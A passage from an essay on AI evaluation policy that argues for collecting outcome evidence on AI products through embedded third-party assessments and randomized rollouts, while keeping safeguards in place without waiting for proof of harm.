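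Some of the terms already suit outcome studies. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and will report which access requests the company declined. The ban on publishing results about internal models would matter little, because outcome studies concern models that the public uses. The time allowed for companies to respond is a greater concern. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security hole, but if a study finds no benefit, there is nothing to fix and a delay would only help sales.

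Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. The same approach would work for claims of benefit. If a company advertises that its agent resolves customers' problems faster and better, assessors could ask for evidence that it resolves them better and publish what they receive.

### The case against waiting

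If the product works, patients miss its benefits while clinics wait for outcome evidence. Suppose the Kenyan clinic trial's estimate of five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients is right, and a chain of clinics with 200,000 visits a year waits two years for a larger trial. About 2,000 patients would have a treatment failure that the software could have prevented.

A manager may also mistake an inconclusive result from a small trial for proof that the product doesn't help. By the time a larger trial ends, the developer may have replaced the model with a much better one. Most uses of a frontier model don't need a trial. Someone who asks for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula can see at once whether the answer works, and loses little if it fails.

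These are good reasons not to make every release wait for proof, but weaker reasons not to collect evidence, because a release can produce it. If the Kenyan chain gave the software to a random half of its clinics immediately, the number of failures from waiting would fall from 2,000 to 1,000, and the chain would learn whether the estimate was right. If the software turned out to be harmful, half the patients would have avoided it. The case for withholding a release from everyone is strongest where the harm would be severe, hard to reverse and slow to appear.

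For safeguards, the argument against waiting is stronger still. If developers needed outcome evidence before adding a filter, they would have to let people come to harm first, and they could justify dropping an existing filter because nobody had shown that it reduced harm. When the possible harm is grave, it makes sense to adopt a safeguard based on evidence about the steps that lead to harm, such as uplift studies, and to place the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove it.
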